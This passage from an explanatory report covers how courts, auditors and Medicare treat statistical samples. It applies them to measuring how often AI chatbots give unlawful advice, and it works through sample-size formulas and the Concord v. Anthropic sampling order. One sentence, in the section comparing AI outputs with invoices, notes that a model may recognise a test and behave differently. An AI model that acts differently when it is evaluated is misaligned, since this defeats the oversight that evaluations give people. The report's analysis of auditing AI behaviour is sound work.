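Even a sound sample may not be enough if the law entitles each person to a separate decision. The most permissive ruling on this question is *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996). Thousands of victims of torture, killings and disappearances had sued the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former ruler of the Philippines. The trial court drew 137 of about 9,500 claims at random. A court-appointed official investigated them, found six invalid and recommended damages, and a jury used the results to set awards for the whole class. The appeals court upheld this, reasoning that the estate's real interest was in the total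 it would have to pay. Parker cited the decision in the Chevron case as proof that random sampling could satisfy due process.

Parker had tried something similar as a trial judge. In a Texas asbestos case, juries decided 160 sample claims, and Parker used the average awards to resolve more than 2,000 others. The Fifth Circuit rejected the plan in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries* (1998), although Parker had found the sample representative. Texas law required proof that asbestos had injured each plaintiff and proof of each plaintiff's losses, and the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution gave the defendant a right to have a jury decide those questions. *Complex Litigation*, a commentary from the University of Texas, notes that one judge agreed with the result but suggested that a properly designed sampling plan could still work.

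Judge Edith Jones had already raised the strict view in a separate opinion in the Chevron case. Jones agreed that the 30 cases were unrepresentative but seriously doubted whether even representative ones could bind thousands of people. She also argued that an unreliable verdict could push a defendant to settle, after which nobody could appeal the verdict.

*Hilao* and *Cimino* conflict mostly over what a defendant is entitled to, rather than over statistics. *Hilao* makes sense when only the total matters, and *Cimino* when the court must decide what happened to each person. *Hilao* is the weaker authority today because the appeals court in the Wal-Mart case had cited it in defending a plan that the Supreme Court then rejected. *Hilao*'s reasoning still fits a case in which a state seeks civil penalties from an AI developer, since the state need not divide the money among users. Medicare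 auditors already use similar reasoning to project overpayments from samples.

### How judges test a sampling method

A jury will usually hear a projected rate from an expert witness. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party offering the expert to show that each of four things is more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
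3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that help judges assess whether a method is reliable. They include whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether specialists generally accept it. Random sampling easily satisfies these criteria, so the arguments are about the particular sample. An expert who draws conversations from logs that omit business accounts, and then testifies about business customers, has applied a reliable method unreliably. An expert who had an AI model label the conversations should be able to say how often the labels were wrong.

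If a sample fails one of these requirements, the judge should exclude the testimony. Lesser flaws affect only its *weight*, meaning that the jury hears the testimony and the other side can challenge it. Judges have often treated serious flaws this way too. Furman (2026), chair of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating Rule 702's requirements as questions of weight. This was part of the reason for a 2023 amendment that wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule.

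The Supreme Court did not decide in the Tyson case whether the study would have passed a *Daubert* hearing, because the company had never asked for one on the statistics. That matters for anyone who cites the case in support of a weak sample, since Kennedy left a study's persuasiveness to the jury only if the study was otherwise admissible.

There is no exact boundary between a flawed analysis that a jury may weigh and one that a court should exclude. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court said that leaving some variables out of a statistical analysis normally makes it less convincing, not inadmissible, though it accepted that some analyses are too incomplete to admit. For AI evidence, it is sensible to draw the line based on how the cases were selected. If lawyers picked the conversations, the court should not let an expert present the result as a rate. If the conversations were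 drawn at random but a modest, known share of the logs was missing, the jury can hear the estimate along with the criticism. A wide margin of error is a reason for exclusion only if the claim needs more precision. An estimate of 6.7 to 17 hours of overtime, if it came from a sound sample, would show that people worked overtime but would be a poor basis for calculating their pay.

Judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for nonbinding guidance. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies jointly produced the fourth edition (2025), which includes a statistics chapter by Kaye and Stern. Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* credits that chapter with naming frequently cited cases in which courts defined the confidence interval wrongly.

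If investigators drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. It is a common error to say that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The calculation also allows only for random differences between samples. In the *Duran* case, the range of 6.7 to 17 hours did not account for the people missing from the sample, so the real uncertainty was greater.

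Schachtman Law's *The Reference Manual’s Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility* (2026) reported in February that the Federal Judicial Center had dropped a chapter on climate science from its version of the manual, while the National Academies still had the chapter online.

### Selected exhibits and summaries

Lawyers can show a jury hand-picked conversations without calling an expert, and the main limit on them is then Rule 403, the rule on unfair prejudice. A judge will rarely exclude the first bad conversation under that rule, but the twentieth is easier to challenge because it adds little proof that the behavior occurred while strengthening the impression that it is common. A developer can offer to admit that the behavior happened and argue that the other 19 conversations would then only alarm the jury. The plaintiff's best answer is that a bare admission doesn't convey how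 severe the advice was or how varied the people who received it were. The Supreme Court accepted in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) that parties may generally prove their case with evidence of their own choosing. A judge can address both concerns by admitting a few conversations and telling the jury how the lawyers found them and that they don't show how often the behavior occurs.

Parties also condense large files into charts. Two federal rules, both in their present form since December 2024, separate charts that count as evidence from those that only help to explain it. Rule 1006 lets a party offer a summary as evidence to prove the content of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, but the party must let the other side examine the records. Rule 107 covers illustrative aids, such as a slide that a lawyer shows during argument, which are not evidence and normally do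 not go with the jurors when they deliberate.

Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot had reviewed all 10 million conversations. A table reporting 600 failures could be admitted under Rule 1006 if the plaintiff could inspect the logs. A slide with three striking quotations from conversations already in evidence would be an illustrative aid. A table of the 20 exhibits titled "Summary of the chatbot's conversations" should fail under Rule 1006 because it would not prove the content of the conversations named in its title. An estimate from 2,000 random conversations goes beyond the records examined, so it requires expert testimony that satisfies Rule 702.

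State courts have their own rules and may not have made the same changes. Rules 107 and 1006 were still on the December *Agenda* (2025) of the Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, so it doesn't cover an AI system's conclusion offered without one. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No federal rule squarely prevents this, according to the abstract that appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*.

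The federal committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and in June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for revision and further study.

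Furman reports that most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether an expert must always vouch for the system, and some argued that unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee's redraft refers to artificial intelligence instead. It requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances.

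No version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bellin's abstract treats the original proposal as dead, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

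The delay matters less for evidence of AI misbehavior than the rule's title suggests. When a plaintiff exhibits a chatbot's dangerous advice, the output is the event in dispute, much like a recording of a threat. The draft rule would not cover it, because the plaintiff isn't asking the jury to believe the advice. The rule would matter when a party has an AI model read 100,000 conversations and count the unlawful ones, because the party wants the jury to believe the count. If an expert presents the count, Rule 702 already applies. Otherwise, until there is a new rule, a judge can still demand proof that the model labels conversations accurately, since Rule 901 requires evidence that a process produces an accurate result.

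### From workers to outputs

Most of these disputes were difficult because people differ. Workers dress at different speeds, and two neighbors may have had different exposure to the same pollutant. AI outputs are in some ways closer to goods, which courts have long let inspectors sample. One precedent on Parker's list, *United States v. 449 Cases Containing Tomato Paste* (1954), approved testing samples from a shipment instead of opening every case. Like cans from one production line, the responses of one model version under the same safeguards and instructions have a common source. The main objection in *Cimino*, which was based on the right to a jury trial, also does not arise if the question is only how often a version fails.

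The comparison with cans is imperfect because users help produce the output, and a version's failure rate can depend heavily on what they ask about. Parker's requirement that a court identify the variables therefore applies in full. The problem of the Wal-Mart managers also applies whenever different businesses have configured the same model differently.

The individual-suit test only partly carries over to chatbot cases. A person injured by a chatbot could use a well-drawn sample in an individual case to show that the version often failed on such questions, so a class of users could too. But no sample would show that the chatbot gave a particular user bad advice. The averages worked in the Tyson case because every worker spent some time on the gear, so 18 minutes was a tolerable guess for most of them. In the invented example, unlawful advice reached 480 of 2 million users and none of the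 others. An average user therefore had about one chance in 4,200 of receiving it, far below the "more likely than not" that a civil claim requires. Each claimant would need the actual conversation and usually evidence of having acted on it.

That conversation often still exists, which is the largest difference from *Mt. Clemens*. The pottery workers needed an inference because nobody had written down their hours, but a chatbot developer may have an exact record of every exchange. If the logs survive, a plaintiff who needs a rate should ask the court to order a random sample from them, as the music publisher Concord did in its copyright suit against the AI company Anthropic. The developer, too, has little excuse for offering the jury anything less than a random sample.

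## How do auditors keep a finding apart from a rate?

Judges decide case by case whether a sample can represent the rest, but financial auditors follow written standards. Auditors usually read only a small part of a company's invoices before approving its accounts, and they choose some of those only because they look wrong. The standards permit this as well as representative sampling, but only a representative sample can show how common errors are.

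Many countries use national editions of International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530), such as *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) from the FRC, the British regulator. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

### Sampling risk, tolerable rates and projection

*Sampling risk* is the risk that an auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the auditor would reach by applying the same checks to every item. The auditor may miss a problem or raise a false alarm. ISA 530 treats a missed problem as the main concern, since a false alarm usually leads only to extra work that corrects it. A court has more reason to worry about false alarms, because a developer that loses on an unrepresentative sample may not get a second review. *Non-sampling risk* is the risk of error from any other cause,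 such as failing to recognize a mistake in a document, and would remain even if the auditor checked every item.

Auditors also test whether a company's staff follow its internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets a *tolerable rate of deviation*, the highest rate of departures from the control at which the auditor could still rely on it as planned. According to the PCAOB, a rate of 5% or less might be reasonable for an auditor who relies heavily on the control, and 10% or more for one who has other evidence.

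With a tolerable rate of 5%, the standard's example treats a sample of 60 items as good enough if it contains no deviations and probably not good enough if it contains two or more. The arithmetic supports this. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a random sample of 60 would contain no deviations only 4.6% of the time, but two or fewer about 42% of the time. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation. A sample would contain one or none about 19% of the time, which is more than the 5% to 10% risk the standard mentions as a possible target.

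Borrowing the 60-item sample size without the 5% tolerable rate would be a mistake. In the invented chatbot's 10 million monthly conversations, a 5% failure rate would mean 500,000 conversations with unlawful advice. A regulator using this method would first have to say what rate it could tolerate, and for some harms it may be unwilling to name one.

When the errors are amounts of money, the auditor *projects* them to all the items from which the sample came. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor then compares the projection with a limit, which is the largest error the accounts could contain without misleading readers, less a safety margin. If the limit is $50,000, a projection of $10,000 is reassuring, but one just under $50,000 is not, because the sample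 may understate the total error by chance.

Both audit standards allow "nonstatistical" samples, including haphazard ones, in which the auditor picks items without a deliberate pattern but also without random numbers. Nobody knows what chance each item had of being selected, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval. An expert's statement that a sample of AI conversations "complied with audit standards" therefore doesn't show a court that the sample was random.

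### Items chosen because they look wrong

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a companion standard on audit evidence, lets an auditor test every item, pick specific items or draw a sample. Specific items may be unusually large, suspicious or of a type that has gone wrong before. The auditor can use any errors found in them as evidence but cannot project those errors to the entire population.

An auditor can still combine a targeted search with a sample by dividing the population into groups. Under ISA 530, the auditor can project results from one group only to that group. An auditor might therefore check every large invoice, sample the small ones, and add the errors found in the large invoices to the errors projected for the small ones.

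The same method would work on the invented chatbot's logs. Suppose a filter flags 3,000 conversations on risky subjects. An auditor reads all of them and finds 600 with unlawful advice, then draws 10,000 at random from the other 9,997,000 and finds none. The auditor could report 600 known failures and, with 95% confidence, no more than about 3,000 others. The plaintiff gets a firm minimum, and the developer gets a limit on what might remain, which the flagged conversations alone could not provide.

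A sample of recorded items cannot reveal what the company left out of its records. The PCAOB gives the example of unrecorded debts, which an auditor might find by checking later payments instead of the list of debts. Likewise, a sample of stored conversations gives no information about deleted ones. An investigator could compare the number of stored conversations with billing records or server counts, which would at least show how many are missing.

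### When can an auditor set an error aside?

Companies often call an error found in a sample a one-off. ISA 530 uses the term *anomaly* for a genuine one-off, defined as an error "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the population. The Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), has the same definition.

Under the British edition, an auditor may treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances. The auditor must have a high degree of certainty that the error is not representative, which requires extra work to show that the rest of the population is unaffected. The company's explanation is not enough. The auditor may then leave the error out of the projection but must still count it once, at its actual size, if nobody has corrected it. Under AS 2315, which has no such exception, auditors should project the errors they find and separately consider what caused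 them.

The strictness makes sense because each error in a small sample has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose a second chatbot, much less reliable than the first, also holds 10 million conversations a month. An investigator reads 2,000 at random and finds four with unlawful advice, which projects to 20,000 a month. If the developer persuades the investigator to set one of the four aside, the estimate falls by 5,000, to 15,000.

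A developer might have a good excuse, for example that the bad conversation took place while an outage had switched off a safety filter for 40 minutes. To satisfy ISA 530, the developer should have to show that the outage caused the failure and that the filter worked for the rest of the month. The investigator would then report the outage separately and examine everything that happened during it. This examination also follows ISA 530, under which an auditor who notices that errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, may examine every item that has it.

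An error can also be important without being common. The PCAOB's AS 2315 and ISA 530 both require the auditor to consider an error's nature and cause as well as its frequency. AS 2315 adds that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for wider inquiry than discovering a mistake. A single email showing that a developer knew about a dangerous fault and hid it would also deserve wider inquiry.

### How many items must an auditor check to find one failure?

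An auditor may expect to find no fraud but be unable to ignore a single case. In *discovery sampling*, the auditor chooses a sample large enough that it will probably include at least one failure if failures are at least as common as a stated rate.

Suppose that a share p of the items are failures. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − p, so n items are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. (This assumes that the population is much larger than the sample.) To be 95% sure of meeting at least one failure, the auditor needs the probability of an entirely sound sample to be no more than 5%:

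(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample that will do, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of items that are failures | Items needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.006% (the first invented chatbot) | 49,928 |

The first row shows where the 60 items in PCAOB's example come from. The last row shows why a regulator would learn almost nothing about a rare failure from a few hundred random conversations, even if the failure affects 600 conversations a month.

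If an auditor checks 299 conversations and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100,000 failures in 10 million conversations, so the result does not show that the model never fails.

If one of the 299 conversations is a failure, the auditor has proved that failures occur but still knows little about the rate. The best estimate is one in 299, or 0.33%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from less than 0.01% to almost 2%. The auditor should then investigate the cause and, if the case requires a rate, draw a larger sample. The formula works only for random selection, so finding no failures in 299 conversations from a targeted search would not set an upper limit on the failure rate in the rest.

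### How Medicare turns a sample into a debt

Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, pays far more claims than anyone could review. When a doctor or care company seems to have billed for services Medicare doesn't cover, contractors for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, can review a sample of claims and demand repayment for the rest.

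Contractors cannot use sampling on every provider. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) calls for sampling when there is a sustained or high level of payment error, and allows it when attempts to educate the provider have failed. Evidence of a high level can include the provider's history, law enforcement information or accusations by employees. By statute, nobody can appeal the finding that the level of error was sustained or high, but the law firm Hall Render notes that a provider can still challenge the projection from the sample and the final amount.

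Chapter 8 of the agency's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* sets out the procedure. The contractor chooses the provider and the period, then defines the population, the sampling unit and the sampling frame. The unit might be one line of a claim, a whole claim or all the claims for one patient. CMS requires every unit in the frame to have a known chance of selection, which is stricter than the audit standards. The contractor draws the sample, decides for each unit whether Medicare paid too much or too little, and projects the result only to the frame. It must also keep a copy of the frame and a record of any random numbers, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work.

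The manual sets no minimum sample size, but the government usually bears the cost of an imprecise estimate. The contractor calculates a one-sided 90% confidence interval and demands only its lower limit, which should be below the true overpayment about nine times in ten.

Suppose that a provider submitted 50,000 claims and a random sample of 100 shows an average overpayment of $40, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the claims vary) of $100. The standard error of the average is $100 divided by the square root of 100, or $10. The lower limit is 1.28 standard errors below the average:

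$40 − (1.28 × $10) = $27.20

The contractor would demand about $1.36 million, although its best estimate is $2 million. If it had reviewed 400 claims with the same average and variation, the standard error would be $5 and the demand about $1.68 million. The extra 300 reviews would raise the demand by $320,000, so the government has a reason to want a bigger sample even if no rule requires one. A contractor may demand the full best estimate if it has achieved high precision and has sound statistical reasons.

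A similar rule would suit a state that seeks penalties from an AI developer for each violation. For the second invented chatbot, four failures in 2,000 conversations gave a best estimate of 20,000 violations. The lower limit of a one-sided 90% interval is about 8,700. Using that limit would reduce the most the state could seek, at California's maximum of $2,500 per violation, from $50 million to about $22 million. The developer would then have little reason to object that chance had inflated the penalty, and the state could narrow the gap between the two amounts by reading more conversations. The lower limit allows only for chance, though, so it would not have corrected the bias in the *Duran* overtime sample.

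### Why the courts accepted it

In the leading decision, *Chaves County Home Health Service, Inc. v. Sullivan* (Mikva, 1991), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld demands against three home health care providers. Reviewers had sampled 200 of more than 1,000 claims from one provider, 200 of more than 2,000 from another and 320 of more than 10,000 from the third. The debts projected from these samples were about $47,000, about $138,000 and over $1.5 million, before successful appeals on individual claims reduced them.

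The government had not chosen these providers at random. It had allegedly received a tip about two of them, and the third had much higher claims than its peers. That doesn't undermine the projections, because each one concerned a single provider and came from a representative sample of that provider's claims. A regulator could likewise investigate one chatbot because of complaints and still measure its failure rate fairly, but it couldn't present the result as the rate for chatbots in general.

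The providers argued that the Medicare statute entitled them to a decision on each claim and that projection took away their right to appeal, since they could not know which claims outside the sample the government was treating as bad. Mikva answered that the government was estimating a total, not deciding that any particular claim outside the sample was bad, and that the estimate only created a presumption the provider could rebut. A provider could contest the decisions on sampled claims, criticize the statistics, draw its own random sample or prove that enough of the other claims were valid. The court acknowledged that this last option could be daunting, but thought it equally daunting for the agency to review every claim. The providers had also never challenged the statistics when they had the chance.

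The court called the statutory question close and deferred to the agency's interpretation under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. The overruling probably doesn't threaten extrapolation. Since the court's decision, Congress has written limits on extrapolation into the Medicare statute, which would make little sense if the practice were unlawful. In a 1986 ruling, CMS, then under an earlier name, argued that sampling was "the only feasible method available" for such large numbers of claims.

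Courts can also accept very small samples. In *Maxmed Healthcare, Inc. v. Burwell* (2016), a federal district court in Texas ruled for the government in a dispute over a $773,967 demand. Reviewers had rejected 39 of the 40 claims they examined. If the sample is random, 39 errors in 40 show that the great majority of claims were bad. Forty AI conversations would be equally informative about a model that failed nearly every time, but almost useless for one that failed once in 10,000 conversations.

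### Why fraud cases are harder

Courts are more divided over sampling when the government or a whistleblower sues under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. A defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The dispute may involve the same kind of medical bills as a Medicare audit, but the plaintiff must also prove that the defendant knew the claims were false or was reckless about it, and a sample showing that 30% of bills were wrong doesn't necessarily prove that.

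In *United States ex rel. Michaels v. Agape Senior Community*, whistleblowers accused a network of 24 nursing homes of submitting false claims. According to The Employment Law Group's *Fourth Circuit Will Rule on Use of Sampling to Establish FCA Liability*, the trial judge refused to let them use sampling to prove either liability or damages, partly because the patients' charts still existed and experts could have reviewed them. The appeals court agreed to consider the issue but decided in 2017 that it shouldn't have. Morgan Lewis' *Proof by Proxy in FCA Suits* explains that the court would not settle the issue before the trial judge's final ruling because the answer depended on the facts of the case and was not a pure question of law.

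Vega (2018), a law review note on health care fraud, groups courts by whether they allowed sampling, refused it, would probably have allowed it with better data or timing, or left the question open. The practical case for sampling is strong. *Statistical Sampling In False Claims Act Litigation* (2025), from NERA, a consultancy that supplies expert witnesses, calls claim-by-claim review unmanageable in cases with tens of thousands of claims. Defendants can reply that a large number of accusations doesn't justify proving each one less carefully, especially accusations of fraud.

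Both positions are reasonable if the court considers the number of violations separately from the developer's state of mind. A random sample of AI conversations could establish roughly how many contained unlawful advice, but the court would need internal messages and earlier complaints to determine what the developer knew.

### How public auditors describe what they cannot project

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, often studies a few sites or cases chosen for a reason. In its reports, the GAO calls such a selection "nongeneralizable" and typically explains that the results can provide examples or insight but cannot support conclusions about the whole population. The GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* also tells auditors to relate the problems they found to the number of cases they examined, and to limit their conclusions if they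 can't project the results to the whole population.

The plaintiff could describe the 20 exhibits from the first hypothetical chatbot in the same way: "Lawyers searched for conversations with unlawful advice and selected these 20. The conversations show that the chatbot gave such advice, but they cannot be used to estimate how often." With this wording, the plaintiff could still prove everything the exhibits can legitimately prove. To follow the GAO's practice fully, the plaintiff would also have to say how many conversations the lawyers read.

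European law has rules closer to AI. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/436, auditors who use samples must choose their size and method so that the samples are representative. Where appropriate, the auditors must also consider changes to the service during the audited period, how algorithms personalize it, and concerns about particular groups, such as minors.

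If a chatbot's developer replaced its model in June, a sample from December would misrepresent the year. A simple random sample might also contain too few conversations with minors to support any conclusion about them, so an auditor would have to sample minors separately and report their rate on its own.

### Are AI outputs enough like invoices?

The comparison works best for conversations that have already happened. CMS stresses that overpayments are fixed amounts, unknown until someone checks, and "are not random variables". Stored conversations are fixed in the same sense. The first hypothetical chatbot gave unlawful advice in 600 conversations last month, and later changes to the model can't alter that number, so an investigator can estimate it much as a Medicare contractor estimates a debt.

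The auditors' approach works less well when a tester sends the model new prompts. The answers depend on the version, the wording and chance, so the tester is observing a process rather than checking a record. The PCAOB warns that observing employees at work provides evidence only about that moment, and that employees may behave differently when watched. Both warnings apply to AI models, because the developer may update the model next week and the model may be able to recognize a test.

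AI conversations are also harder to classify than invoices. An auditor can usually check an invoice against the delivery, but two lawyers may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was unlawful advice. Medicare claims fall somewhere in between. Whether a patient needed a nurse's visit is a matter of judgment, and the providers in *Chaves* got many of the reviewers' decisions reversed. The remedy there was to let the provider contest each decision in the sample and then recalculate the projection. A developer should have the same opportunity, since one wrongly labeled conversation can change an estimate as much as one anomaly. Under ISA 530, auditors also settle what counts as an error when they design the sample. For AI, both sides could agree on a written definition before anyone reads a conversation.

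Auditors' rule for missing records would need more adaptation. Under ISA 530, an item that the auditor cannot check counts as an error, and Medicare contractors treat a claim as improper if the provider doesn't supply the records. The rule discourages companies from losing unfavorable documents, and it distorts the results little when error rates are already several percent. But if 1% of the first invented chatbot's conversations were missing, counting them all as failures would raise its rate from 0.006% to about 1%, more than 160 times the true figure. A fairer report would give both the rate among the surviving conversations and the overall rate if every missing one were a failure. A court could still apply the harsher rule to a developer that deleted conversations after it had a duty to keep them.

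Payment errors can also offset each other. Medicare subtracts underpayments from overpayments, and the court in *Chaves* accepted that minor errors tend to balance out over many claims. That is a good reason to trust a total, but a chatbot's safe answer to one user does not offset its dangerous advice to another.

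## How large must a random sample of AI conversations be?

An auditor would need to read about 50,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the first hypothetical chatbot's failures. Measuring how common those failures are takes many more. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California copyright case, two experts and a judge worked out the sample size needed to measure an event they expected to be just as rare, occurring in 0.006% of records.

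### How the court came to order a sample

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. They allege that Anthropic trained its Claude models on their song lyrics without permission and that Claude reproduces the lyrics for users. Anthropic said that customers do not typically use Claude to find lyrics. The publishers wanted to check this against Claude's logs, but they and Anthropic argued for months about search terms. In March 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen accepted that the broadest searches might be technically infeasible and suggested a sample instead. She warned in the *Order re Tentative Rulings and Setting Discovery Hearing* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that both sides would have to accept results that are "good but decidedly not perfect".

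Two weeks later, in the same court's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), van Keulen told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of its records from September 2023 to March 2024. The sample had to include records from before and after the suit and keep each output with its prompt. The judge also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the whole six months. This condition was sensible because Anthropic would draw the sample from its own logs and could otherwise have challenged it after seeing bad results.

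"Statistically significant" was the wrong term for a sample, as it had been in the *Chevron* pollution case. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic and its expert in the dispute, made the same point in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025) and took the judge to mean a "representative" sample. Chen defined this as one large enough to estimate accurately how often users ask for lyrics. The records must also be drawn at random from the whole period.

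### From a margin of error to a sample size

Anthropic proposed a sample of 1 million records, and the publishers wanted 24.5 million. Chen put the total number of records at hundreds of millions. Both sides used a 95% confidence level, and for the purpose of the calculation, the publishers accepted Anthropic's assumption that users ask for lyrics in 0.006% of records. They disagreed over the relative margin of error. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers wanted 5% and Anthropic wanted 25%.

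Call a record a *hit* if it shows the behavior in question, and suppose that a share p of all records are hits. The share in a random sample of n records will differ from p by chance, typically by about one standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Dividing that distance by p gives the relative margin of error, and rearranging the equation gives the sample size:

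n = Z²(1 − p) / (pE²)

- n is the number of records the sample needs.
- Z is the number of standard errors for the chosen confidence level, which is 1.96 for 95%.
- p is the expected prevalence.
- E is the relative margin of error, written as a proportion, so 25% is 0.25.

Chen calculated the first three sample sizes below. The other two rows use the same formula.

| Expected prevalence (p) | Relative margin (E) | Records needed (n) | Expected hits (n × p) |
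|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25% | 614,595 | 61 |
| 0.01% | 20% | 960,304 | 96 |
| 0.006% | 25% | 1,024,365 | 61 |
| 0.006% | 11.3% | about 5 million | 300 |
| 0.006% | 5% | about 25.6 million | 1,537 |

A relative margin of 25% around an estimate of 0.006% gives a narrow interval, from 0.0045% to 0.0075%. Opinion polls usually report an absolute margin, such as plus or minus three percentage points, which would be useless here because three points is 500 times the estimated rate. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, therefore define the margin relative to the proportion. They compared four common ways of calculating an interval and found that, with the margin defined this way, all four performed fairly similarly for a given sample size. So for rare behaviors, experts should usually spend more time arguing about the margin than about the type of interval.

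### Why the number of hits matters

The first and third rows of the table need very different numbers of records but have the same margin, because each sample should contain about 61 hits. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and the formula for a 95% interval reduces to:

E ≈ 1.96 / √(np)

Here np is the expected number of hits. Sixty hits give a margin of about 25%, 300 give 11.3%, and about 1,540 give 5%. To halve the margin, an investigator needs four times as many hits and so four times as many records. The publishers' margin was a fifth of Anthropic's, so they needed roughly 25 times the sample.

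The formula also requires a guess at the rate the sample is meant to measure. Chen based the guess on a manual review of some records during the earlier negotiations. If the true rate were 0.001%, a sample of 5 million would contain about 50 hits instead of 300, and the margin would be 28%, wider than the one the publishers had rejected as too imprecise. A court could avoid relying on the guess by ordering records in random batches until the sample contains an agreed number of hits. Stopping at 300 would give a margin of about 11% whether the behavior is common or rare, but nobody would know the final cost in advance.

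### Why the share of the population hardly matters

The uncertainty in an estimate from a random sample comes from how many hits happen to land in the sample, so the formula does not include the total number of records. If 0.006% of records are hits, a random sample of 5 million will contain about 300 of them whether it comes from 500 million records or 50 billion. Anthropic correctly answered in advance the criticism that its sample of 1 million records was too small because it would have been well under 1% of the total.

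The size of the population matters only when the sample is a substantial part of it. An investigator who has already read half the records is uncertain only about the other half. The *finite-population correction* accounts for this by reducing the required sample from n to n / (1 + n/N), where N is the size of the population. This correction probably explains why the publishers asked for 24.5 million records when the formula gives 25.6 million. The two figures match if the dataset held about 566 million records, which would fit Chen's "hundreds of millions", but the exact number is under seal. The correction is only about 4% even for a sample this large, and it would be less than 1% for a sample of 5 million.

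Anthropic also cited employment cases in which courts had approved smaller percentages for larger groups. One allowed a 5% sample of 43,000 people and another a 15% sample of 13,000. The percentages differ by a factor of three, but the samples are almost the same size, at about 2,150 and 1,950 people. Neither would help to measure an event with a rate of 0.006%, since a sample of 2,000 would contain no instances of it about 89% of the time. A court should therefore not copy a percentage or sample size from an earlier case without checking how common the behavior was.

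### The order for 5 million records

At a hearing in May 2025, the experts were closer to agreement than their clients were. The publishers' expert, Buchan, accepted that margins of error from 5% to 25% could be valid, and Chen accepted 10% to 50%. The ranges overlap between 10% and 25%. At the assumed prevalence, a 10% margin requires a sample of roughly 6.4 million, and a 25% margin requires roughly 1 million.

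In the court's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (May 23, 2025), van Keulen set the sample at 5 million prompt-output pairs, with a margin of error of about 11.3%. Half were to be drawn at random from September 22 to October 18, 2023, the day the suit began, and half from October 19, 2023 to March 22, 2024. Because the first period is 27 days and the second is 156, anyone who wants a single rate for the six months will have to reweight the halves.

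The publishers had proposed taking records from fixed calendar days around the filing. Chen objected that weekdays differ from weekends, that Claude's user base was changing quickly, and that the publishers' own investigators might have been unusually active on those days. The judge's plan solved most of these problems by drawing at random from all the days in each period.

Equal halves also made it possible to compare Claude before and after the suit. If Anthropic had spread 1 million records evenly over the six months, only about 148,000 would have come from before the suit, with about nine expected hits. Under the order, each half should contain about 150 hits, which gives a margin of error of 16%.

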